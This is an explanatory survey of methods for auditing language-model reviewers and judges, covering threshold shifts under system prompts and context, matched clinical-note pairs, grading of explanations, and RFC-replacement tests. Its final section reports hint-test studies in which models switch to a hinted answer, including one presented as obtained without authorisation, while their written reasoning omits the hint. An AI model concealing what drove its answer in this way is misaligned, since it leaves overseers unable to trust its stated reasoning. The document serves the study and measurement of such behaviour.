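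Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied models whose discrimination was much higher and so had more room to fall. They gave 13 models a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and counted a refusal as a flag. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering directly, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that stressed refusing. Discrimination (d′) changed less, averaging 2.46 under the prompts about answering and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. After allowing for differences between models and in how explicit the prompts were, the type of prompt explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in c and 8.0% of that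 in d′.

That supports the volume-knob account in a setting where models do well, with two reservations. First, an instruction to refuse tells the model to move its threshold, so it is unsurprising that the threshold moved. Second, the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result mostly concerns open-weight models.

### A prompt that did improve detection

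The wording of a task can also make a model better at it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) started with step-by-step explanations that human annotators had confirmed as sound, each for a moral judgement about a pictured situation. They damaged some by removing a step the judgement depended on, introducing a contradiction, or inventing a detail. A verifier model then looked for the errors under three different prompts.

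| Prompt to the verifier | Omissions detected | Sound explanations flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Defines the three types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Also asks whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Defining the error types raised detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false positives, which is a large and real gain. Part of the gain may have arisen because the verifier had already detected missing steps but hadn't classified them as "errors". The value of c also fell, even though false positives did not rise, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint rose when omissions began to look more suspicious. A lower c should therefore always be read alongside the false positive rate.

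The extra instruction to look for missing premises raised recall on omissions from 79% to 90%, which would have looked like progress if reported alone, but it also raised the false-positive rate by 30 points. With a d′ of 1.65, a verifier that only lowered its threshold until it flagged half of the sound explanations would have caught about 95% of omissions, more than the 90% caught with the instruction. The verifier also got worse at finding contradictions (from 98% to 82%) and invented details (from 99% to 80%). Park and colleagues suggest that it was over-applying the category it had been told to look for.

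People can also appear to judge better when they are only readier to object. In the main part of the study, 800 participants each read one explanation, with its final judgement, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When the judgement disagreed with the benchmark's label, 48% of those shown an omission reported an error, compared with 31% when it agreed. But participants also reported errors in 27% of the sound explanations that came with a wrong judgement, compared with 4% of those with a right one. Their d′ for omissions was therefore lower with the wrong judgement, at about 0.56 compared with 1.26. These figures are rough, since each rate rests on about 100 people, but they give no sign that a wrong verdict made people read more carefully. Participants seem to have reported errors in the reasoning because they disliked the verdict.

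### When the context is real evidence

One objection to calling any of this bias is that the context may carry real information. A scanner's warning is usually informative, and a junior developer's code may deserve the closer look mentioned earlier.

Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at sound code should not produce more false positives, yet false positives rose almost as fast as recall. They also observe that a reassuring context often pushed recall below the neutral baseline, so the models passed flaws that they could detect without that context.

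The first observation counts against the idea that the models examined the code more closely and detected more. But information about an author can be useful in other ways. A reviewer who has examined a function thoroughly and is still undecided can reasonably consider how often code from that source is flawed, and flag on weaker evidence if it often is. This catches more flaws but also flags more sound code, while d′ stays the same. Similarly, if the context is reassuring and gives the reviewer good reason to think flaws are rare, the reviewer should let more doubtful items through, even though a few will be flawed. So a rational reviewer could produce both of the patterns that Shahriar and colleagues cite.

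It is possible to work out how strong the information would have to be. For a reviewer that wants as few wrong verdicts as possible, the best threshold is

c = −ln(odds) / d′

where the odds are the number of flawed items for every sound one. Dividing by d′ means that the less a reviewer can learn from the item, the more it should lean on what it knew beforehand. In the invented example, a c of −0.13 is the best choice if about 51% of notes are flawed, and −0.71 is the best choice if about 55% are. The model would only need to believe that a warning made a flaw four points likelier to justify all 42 additional flags. Most of the models in the code reviews had a d′ near or below 0.25, so quite modest beliefs about junior developers could excuse very large shifts.

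The harm a mistake would do affects the calculation in the same way as the odds. The prompts about breaches and delays specified which mistakes would be very harmful, and a reviewer that takes this seriously should move its threshold.

Some results are harder to defend. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions when told that a scan had marked them VULNERABLE, which makes sense only on the assumption that such a mark makes a vulnerability less likely. Mistral Small 3 became more likely to flag code marked SAFE and less likely to flag code that had passed its security checks, and it is hard to think of assumptions that would justify both changes. The direction of a shift and its consistency across wordings can therefore reveal a problem that the shift's existence alone cannot.

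Judging the size of a shift takes a case in which the right size is known. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open-weight models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. This information is plainly legitimate, and an ideal reasoner would respond to it by a fixed amount. Its log-odds that a text came from an AI should rise, for every text, by

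ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, moved by less than this. Most of the versions trained further as assistants moved by more, so they were right to respond to the base rate but responded too much. Discrimination stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts.

An auditor can run this test on any reviewer that exposes its probabilities. If the context is a line about a junior developer, with no number, the test doesn't apply directly unless the organisation has records of how often junior developers' code is flawed. Without those records, a threshold shift alone doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. It does rule out the claim that the context helped the model detect flaws, however many of the new verdicts are correct.

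### Matched pairs

Recall and false positive rates are easiest to interpret when the sound items differ from the flawed ones only in lacking the flaw. Otherwise a model might separate the two groups by length, style or topic. A matched pair is a flawed item and a version with only that flaw repaired. The model judges each without seeing the other.

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence. In one example, the flawed note names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the correct note names *Haemophilus influenzae*. They tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Their main measure is the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which the model flags the flawed note and clears the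 correct one.

This measure exposes a reviewer that F1, a popular score, flatters. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really flawed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "error" to every note in a set where half are flawed has a recall of 1 and a precision of ½, so its F1 is 2 × ½ × 1 / (½ + 1) = 2/3, which many readers would take for a moderate result. Its both-correct rate is zero, because it gets the sound note wrong in every pair. Any model's both-correct rate can't exceed either its recall or the share of sound notes it clears. Gemma 3-4B, one of Google's small models, came close to this extreme. It flagged 94.2% of flawed notes but cleared only 7.2% of sound ones, and got both notes right in 4.6% of pairs. On one of the English sets, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates,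 so a hospital choosing by F1 would have picked a model that was among the worst at telling flawed notes from sound ones.

Tossing a fair coin for each of the two notes gets both right 25% of the time (½ × ½). Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, with 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, a medical model, with 25.7%.

Falling below 25% sounds like being worse than a guess, but it doesn't quite mean that. A coin weighted to say "error" 90% of the time would get both notes right in only 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1), so 25% is the most that guessing can achieve on average. A model can also fall below it while having some real discrimination, if it flags nearly everything. A fairer test compares the pairs it gets right with those it gets exactly backwards, clearing the flawed note and flagging the sound one. Pairs in which it flags both notes add equally to recall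 and to false positives, so they cancel:

recall − false positive rate = both-correct rate − backwards rate

If a model can't tell the versions apart, its both-correct and backwards rates should be about equal, because each pair of differing verdicts is then a coin toss, as in McNemar's test. Qwen 3-4B and Gemma 3-4B are both among the 13 models "below chance", but only Gemma looks close to guessing. Qwen flagged 83.5% of flawed notes and 72.2% of sound ones, a difference of 11.3 points. Its both-correct rate was 17.0%, so its backwards rate must have been roughly 6%. When it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about three times in four. Gemma's both-correct rate was 4.6% and its backwards rate about 3%.

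In a related adjustment, Zhang and Beheshti compare each both-correct rate with the rate expected if a model's verdicts on the two notes were independent, which is recall multiplied by the share of sound notes cleared. The observed rate was lower for every model on every set, by about a quarter on average. Two notes that share all but one sentence tend to get the same verdict, which suggests that the shared text often affects the verdict more than the sentence that makes one note wrong.

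The models' threshold for flagging errors varied here too. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 78% of the notes in an English set and 41% of those in its Chinese counterpart, although half the notes in each were flawed. A more conservative prompt, which told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous, moved seven of the 15 models from over-flagging to under-flagging on at least one set. It raised some both-correct rates and lowered others, by as much as 12.8 points, and at least 13 models stayed below 25% under either prompt. Stronger models do better. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 42.3% on a set where the best of the 15 scored 24.3%.

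The models also had to quote the words in the note that they flagged as wrong. Zhang and Beheshti used these quotations to find the source of the failures, focusing on pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the largest set, the quotation from the flawed note matched the erroneous sentence 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In an average of 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the erroneous sentence from the flawed note and the corrected sentence from the sound one. It missed the relevant sentence in both notes in only 18% of pairs.

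Zhang and Beheshti interpret this to mean that the models can find the right passage but can't tell whether it is wrong. But the models may have quoted that passage only because it was prominent. The prompt instructed them to answer "no" unless they could quote the exact words at fault, so a model inclined to flag a note had to quote something. In a note about a patient with an infection, the sentence that names the cause is an obvious choice whether or not it is correct. Zhang and Beheshti accept that this prominence may explain some of the matches.

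On either reading, someone who checked only the flawed note would see a correct verdict supported by a quotation of the sentence containing the error, and would probably record a genuine detection. They would discover the mistake only by checking the corrected note too, much as changing the date in the question revealed that the model objected to every old standard.

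## Grading whether the explanation names the real flaw

In the clinical study, models often quoted the incorrect sentence without identifying what was wrong with it. An auditor therefore has to grade both whether an explanation cites the right sentence and whether it correctly describes the error.

### A grading procedure

The auditor should establish the real flaw before reading the model's explanations. A patch helps, but it shows only what changed, and the reason may be in a bug report or a developer discussion. Lu and colleagues collected all three sources for each vulnerability and had GPT-5 condense them into a root cause, meaning the condition that triggers the flaw and the operation that then goes wrong. The evidence was inconclusive for 94 vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers reviewed these, determined the root cause of 14 and discarded the other 80. They also drew 100 of the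 remaining vulnerabilities at random and worked out the causes without seeing GPT-5's version, which matched theirs every time. The 14 and the 100 together became the test set.

The rubric below then sorts the explanations into five grades. Its examples are about the code that crashes when it loads a file containing duplicate names. GPT 5.2 gave the last example, and the others are invented.

| Grade | What the explanation does | Example |
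|---|---|---|
| Exact | Gives the trigger and the operation that fails | Duplicate names in the file fail an assertion and crash the process |
| Partial | Omits an essential link | The code never validates the file |
| Another real flaw | Names a different defect that an expert confirms | A memory leak elsewhere in the function, if there is one |
| Vague | Makes a complaint that would fit most code | Input handling may be insecure |
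| Non-existent | Names a defect that the item doesn't have | A potential dangling pointer |

The sprintf complaint about the memcached function would get the lowest grade, because the missing length check was real but harmless there.

"Another real flaw" needs its own grade because an answer key rarely lists everything wrong with an item. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine-learning papers and asked models to find them. They point out that a model might report a genuine mistake already in the paper and lose credit unfairly. They reduced this risk by using only papers accepted by a leading conference after peer review, but reviewers miss mistakes too. An auditor checking whether a model recognised the known flaw should give no credit for a different real one, but should not record it as invented either.

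Graders should see the item, the real flaw and the explanation, but not the context in which the model wrote it. Otherwise a grader who expects pressure to produce nonsense may mark down borderline explanations from the pressured prompts. The auditor can hide the context by shuffling explanations from all the prompts together and deleting phrases that reveal it, such as "despite the author's experience". At least two people should grade a sample independently, so that the auditor knows how often graders using the same rubric disagree.

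With thousands of explanations, a model will probably have to do most of the grading, and people need to check its work. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error, and explain their choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded 700 explanations of correct choices, with instructions to give no credit for a generic remark that one answer was more accurate or for naming some other error. It accepted 622 and rejected 78. A human annotator checked 42 of the acceptances and agreed with all of them, and checked all 78 rejections and overturned ten. Six of those ten concerned an answer that had left out an essential detail.

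Li and colleagues conclude that the grader was too strict and that their scores are a lower bound. That is probably right, but although they found no errors in 42 acceptances, the error rate among acceptances could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate the grader would have wrongly accepted about 40 of the 622 explanations, more than the ten it wrongly rejected. The annotator could also see the grader's decisions, which makes agreement more likely. An auditor mainly worried about undeserved credit should check more of the acceptances, without showing the checker the grader's decision.

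A grader may also favour models from its own family, so this is worth checking. Two of the seven models were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 50% of their 26 explanations in the checked sample, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 73% for the annotator, so there was no sign of favouritism here.

### How often correct verdicts come with wrong reasons

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, on the 114 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. They ran each function with a plain prompt and again with one that named the type of flaw to look for, which gave 4,560 outputs. GPT-5 compared the root cause in each output with the reference. It recorded a mismatch if the output gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, omitted an essential causal link, or made only a generic complaint. An output could contain mistakes in its intermediate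 steps and still match.

Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a mismatched reason. The share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw. Some of that improvement may be due to the hint itself, since a model told the type has fewer ways to give the wrong reason.

Two human annotators checked 400 of GPT-5's grades, half of them matches and half mismatches. GPT-5 was wrong about 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches, so it was also too strict. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches were really matches, and about 25 of the 1,669 matches were really mismatches. The corrected share is

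(725 − 65 + 25) / 2,394 ≈ 28.6%

The grader's mistakes therefore make little difference to the headline figure of 30.3%. It matters more which verdicts the figure counts. Ten models judging 114 vulnerable functions can give at most 1,140 correct "vulnerable" verdicts per prompt, but the plain prompt produced 1,172 correct verdicts, so the total must include correct "safe" verdicts on patched code, which had no flaw left to name. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of detections with a wrong reason, which can be far higher. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the real cause for under 10% of them, so at least seven in eight of its detections had the wrong reason.

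The models' accuracy was also close to chance. They gave correct verdicts in 1,172 of 2,280 attempts (51%), and naming the type of flaw raised this only to 54%. When half the items are flawed and a model is barely better than guessing, many of its correct verdicts will be lucky, and good reasons for them would be surprising. The 30.3% figure is a fair warning about these models on these functions, but I would not use it as a general rate for competent reviewers.

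The hand check also produced a list of 12 ways the reasoning failed. GPT-5 used it to classify all 2,846 mismatches, including those behind wrong verdicts. The most common failures were misreading what the code does and building a case from supporting evidence while ignoring a check that refutes it. Models less often invented variables or function calls. A grader who looked only for made-up code would therefore pass most of the wrong explanations.

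### Counting a wrong reason as a miss

The scores change a good deal if a correct verdict earns credit only when its reason is right. For example, a model might flag 80 of 100 flawed functions but name the real flaw in only 50 of them, and also flag 40 of 100 sound functions.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80/100 = 80% | 80/120 = 67% | 73% |
| A wrong reason counts as a miss | 50/100 = 50% | 50/90 = 56% | 53% |
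| A wrong reason counts as a miss and a false alarm | 50/100 = 50% | 50/120 = 42% | 45% |

Lu and colleagues used the middle rule. For Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the F1 scores were about 60% to 65% on verdicts alone and about 29% to 50% with reasons included. The middle rule leaves the 30 wrongly explained detections out of the precision calculation, although a developer would still have to read them. The last row shows what share of the reports are worth acting on.

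The rule was also generous in counting an output as a correct "safe" verdict when the model flagged patched code but its reasoning recognised the fix or raised some other concern. That may be fair as a test of understanding, but the developer still gets a false alarm. Only 14 of the 400 outputs checked by hand were of this kind.

The share of correct verdicts with a good reason can make a model that is seldom correct look better than it is. On a set of difficult items used by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave a supporting reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, compared with 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o mini was right so rarely that only about 20% of all items got both a correct verdict and a supporting reason, compared with about 77% for Claude. This share of all items is the safer measure for comparing two contexts. If an alarming prompt raises recall but not the share of flawed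 items whose real flaw the model names, the extra detections are not genuine.

Lu and colleagues also tested models on each vulnerable function together with its patched version. A model passed a pair only if it gave the real cause of the vulnerability and handled the patched version correctly. Every model passed fewer than 30% of the pairs. That percentage is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never identified the vulnerability, so it doesn't support their conclusion that a model which identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time.

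Newer tools scored higher in an exploratory run. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look up the rest of the project's code, reached F1 scores of 78% and 81% when their reasons were graded too.

Even an explanation that names the exact flaw may depend on superficial features of the code. To test this, Lu and colleagues took 100 small synthetic programs, removed comments and names that gave the answer away, and then rewrote the code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They left the lines containing the flaw unchanged. With the plain prompt, the average F1 with reasons included fell by 26.7 percentage points, from 53.5% to 26.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23%. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the average fell by 14.5 points.

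Some of the earlier correct explanations may therefore have depended on the code looking familiar. But the rewriting also made the programs harder to read, and a competent human reviewer would probably lose accuracy too. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. With prompts that named the flaw type, its F1 rose from 51% to 58% after the rewriting, and Lu and colleagues suggest that its training had prepared it for such changes. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so it may just have become more likely to flag code that looked odd.

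### Nine verdicts that flipped

The experiments described so far in this section did not push the models towards a verdict. Shahriar and colleagues graded explanations from prompts that did. They took nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had called safe, both with the neutral prompt and when the author was described as a junior developer. It called all nine vulnerable when the author was described as a former Project Zero engineer. Scoring only the verdicts would count nine new detections, but the researchers found that two of the explanations named the actual vulnerability, two were partly right, and five were clearly wrong.

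The code with the duplicate names is one of the five, and GPT 5.2 explained it three times. With the neutral prompt it wrote "Uses pointers to stable elements; logic safe". With the junior developer it found "no obvious memory-safety or injection issues". With the engineer it wrote "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer". The last explanation contradicts the first about the same pointers, and the first was right. None of the three mentions that the code fails to validate the names. Comparing explanations across contexts requires nothing extra, and a contradiction shows that at least one of them is wrong before anyone consults the answer key.

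If two in nine named the real flaw, the true rate for such flips could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60% (an exact 95% interval), because there are so few cases. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words, which could turn a good diagnosis into a partial one. That limit doesn't easily explain the dangling pointer, though, because "duplicate attribute names fail an assertion and crash the process" would have fitted.

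A bigger problem is that the check doesn't measure how often GPT 5.2 gives wrong reasons for correct verdicts when the prompt is neutral. If that rate were 30%, close to the pooled figure from Lu and colleagues, five or more of the nine explanations would be wrong about 10% of the time, even if the engineer's credentials had no effect on their quality. GPT 5.2 had also already missed these nine functions twice, so they were probably harder than average and more likely to get a wrong explanation in any context. A fair comparison would use functions that GPT 5.2 flags in one neutral run and clears in another, and would shuffle the explanations from the neutral and credentials prompts together for grading.

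The check is therefore good evidence that a model can flip to the right verdict and still explain it incorrectly, and it suggests that GPT 5.2 often does this. It does not show what caused the verdicts, because whether an explanation is correct does not determine whether it is faithful.

### Judges that check for replaced documents

Shah and colleagues built the grading of reasons into their test. They used the index of Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. The index records which RFC replaced which, so it provides an answer key without human labelling. They selected 48 replacements and wrote four kinds of answer to questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?"

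| Item | Document cited | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An RFC that a newer one had already replaced | Flawed |
| Control | The newer RFC | Sound |
| Date control | The older RFC, at a date before its replacement existed | Sound |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one amended but did not replace | Sound |

The date controls expose a judge that objects to every old document, and the decoys expose one that objects whenever a newer document exists on the same subject. Each judge saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, minus any sentence that stated the replacement. It had to choose a reason for each objection from a list that included "replaced", "not yet published", "content error" and "unsupported". A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason.

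Most of the experiment concerned an extra line of context that gave the cited document's status, taken from an amendment record. When the record was correct, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup in the record, without any model, would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

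| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record, although they saw the same two texts in both cases. The drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements, 12 of which were also in the first half. Believing a false statement doesn't fully explain the drop, because "no replacement recorded" was true and hardly helped.

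Trusting something labelled an "amendment record lookup" is defensible and has benefits. The record correctly listed the decoys as in force, and seeing it cut the number that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged as replaced from 8 of 48 to none. The warning led GPT-5.5 to catch the real faults again, but it also brought back 8 false alarms. Gemini and Claude followed the same pattern. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. If they had weighed the two against each other, the warning should have helped them catch faults without causing many false alarms on the decoys.

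The list of permitted reasons affected what the test could detect. Gemini raised no objection in any of its 23 misses under the "in force" line. In a later run, the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the evidence, and Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. GPT-5.5 chose it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. So Gemini had often detected the problem but had no way to report it. An auditor who uses a closed list should include an option for conflicting evidence, because otherwise the audit may count a gap in the list as a failure of the model.

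In the pilot, the date controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, flagged old documents whatever the date. It caught 42 of the 48 faults with the reason "replaced", about as many as the leading judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, including one where a correct answer was passed, cut those false alarms to 5. The four judges in the main experiment passed nearly all the date controls.

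On the decoys, the judges seem to have used a subtler shortcut, treating resemblance as evidence of replacement. They flagged a decoy only when the two documents had nearly identical titles. Gemma caught 29 of 33 faults when the titles nearly matched but only 2 of 15 when they differed. This shortcut is often sensible for RFCs, because a new version tends to keep the old title and much of the abstract. But a contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract, so a judge that gave the right reason throughout this test might miss it.

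### Stock complaints and long lists

An explanation can match the real flaw because it would have matched almost any flaw. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, Gemini sometimes saw only the citation, without either document's text. It then objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for only 11. A scorer who accepted any objection would have given it a perfect score, even though it can't have learned much from the citation alone.

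The same loose scoring also penalises judges unfairly. When the judges had both texts but no record, Claude objected to 19 of the 48 controls, Gemini to 22 and Gemma to 19. None of these objections concerned replacement. Gemma labelled all of its objections "content error", perhaps because the question used the old document's title and the answer cited a document with a different number.

Free-text explanations are more exposed to this problem because stock phrases are easy to write. A remark about missing bounds checks could apply to almost any C function, and a call for more evidence could apply to almost any study. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise unjustified causal claims. Its rubric gives no credit for a generic "more research is needed". The model has to identify the particular weakness, specify what missing information would settle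 the question, and decline to endorse the claim until it has that information.

An auditor can estimate how often stock phrases get credit by randomly reassigning the explanations to other functions and grading each one against the flaw in its new function. Apart from coincidences, none should match. If 15% still do, the rubric is too loose or the flaws are too much alike. The test works best when the functions have flaws of the same general type, since a remark about bounds checks will obviously fail to match a missing permission check.

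Long lists of suspicions also get undeserved credit, because each extra suspicion is another chance to match the real flaw. Xi and colleagues asked models to rank the passages of a paper most likely to contain a serious error. A model succeeded if the planted error appeared in its top three passages or, on a more lenient measure, its top ten.

| Model | Success with three passages | Success with ten passages |
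|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5's score doubled with no change in the model. The ranking also changed, with Gemini ahead of Claude at three passages and behind it at ten. Ten suggestions may be acceptable for Xi and colleagues' purpose of directing human reviewers to passages worth checking. But when a model gives ten reasons for a single verdict and one of them names the real flaw, it is hard to say that the model recognised the flaw.

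The simplest remedy is to ask for one main reason and grade only that. If the review tool normally produces a list, the auditor can grade the first item and also report the number of false suspicions. As with the clinical notes, if the model raises the same suspicion about the repaired version, that suspicion should get no credit.

Lists of reasons can also distort a comparison between contexts. An alarming prompt may lead a model to list more suspicions, which could raise the share of reports that mention the real flaw even if the model's judgement has not improved. Requiring the same number of reasons for every prompt prevents this.

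### Naming the flaw but endorsing the claim

A model can also describe the real flaw and then give the wrong verdict. In one case from Geng and colleagues, golfers who use a certain brand of ball get better scores, but they also tend to have more experience and train harder. A good reviewer would point out that the experience and training could explain the scores and would not credit the ball. Some models make the first point in cases like this but still endorse the causal claim.

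On 1,000 such cases, five models identified the weakness 77% to 91% of the time. But in 48% to 55% of all cases, they identified it and failed to give a verdict that fit it. Llama 3.3 70B identified the weakness most often, in 91.2% of cases, but its verdict followed from its diagnosis in only 41.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 87.2% and 32.0%.

All five models are old, and the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the cases and the scoring. On another 1,360 cases from the same benchmark, in which a correlation made a false causal claim tempting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the claim in 1.5% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 15.1%. Some of the apparent diagnoses may also have been stock caveats. A model that mentions possible confounding whenever it discusses a study will often be right, but it may not have given the point any weight in that particular case.

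An audit that grades explanations only when the verdict is correct would miss these failures. The auditor should also grade the explanations of wrong verdicts, particularly those that a reassuring context has flipped from "flawed" to "sound". If such an explanation still describes the real flaw, the model could find the flaw despite the context but failed to carry it through to the verdict. A developer who read only the reports with a "flawed" verdict would miss that description.

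## Checking whether the explanation admits what moved the verdict

A model's explanation can identify the real flaw precisely but omit the line in the prompt about a junior developer that changed the verdict. The auditor knows what was added to the prompt, so they can check whether the explanation mentions it.

### The hint test

Researchers usually run this check on multiple-choice questions, using a hint that points to one of the options. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows these steps:

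1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the remaining explanations acknowledge the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate, although most studies call it a faithfulness rate. The third step excludes cases where the model ignored the hint, because there is no influence to disclose. This discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, a study of several such hints, models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of instances.

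Some answers would have changed without the hint, so a correction for chance is needed. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write the corrected rate as

disclosure rate = (1/α) × (explanations that mention the hint) / (answers that moved to the hint)

with a maximum of 1. Here α is the estimated share of those moves that the hint caused. The usual way to estimate it assumes that chance changes fall evenly on all the other options, so that moves to options without a hint show how many to expect:

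α = 1 − q / [(n − 2)p]

In this formula, n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, and q is the share on which it moved to any other option. Suppose that on 200 questions with four options, 60 answers move to the hint and 20 move to one of the other two options. Chance accounts for about 10 of the 60 moves, so α is 5/6. If 15 of the explanations for those 60 answers mention the hint, the raw rate is 25% and the corrected rate is 30%.

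If a model is capable of finding the right answer, a chance change in its answer is more likely to land on the right one than on any particular wrong one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, all 16 would have looked like cases of following a hint without admitting it. Hints that point to wrong answers reduce this problem.

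### What models have disclosed

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The hints lowered average accuracy across 13 tasks by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers but rarely mentioned the hints.

In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others should have been more troubling, such as a message giving the answer and telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised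 access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

Explanations that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Explanations also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Anthropic then tried to raise disclosure by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its written reasoning. The disclosure rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second. The training rewarded right answers rather than disclosure, which may explain why the gains were limited.

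Young's study repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment could explain the difference.

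The definition of an admission matters a good deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One grader accepted any explanation that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Type of hint | Disclosed, by keywords and panel | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
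|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the keywords and panel accepted 883 explanations that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that they rejected. A model that mentions the professor but then argues for the answer as if it had reached it independently has hardly admitted the professor's influence. The choice of grader also affected the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one grader and seventh under the other. An auditor should therefore report mentions and admissions separately, and should not compare rates from studies that graded them differently.

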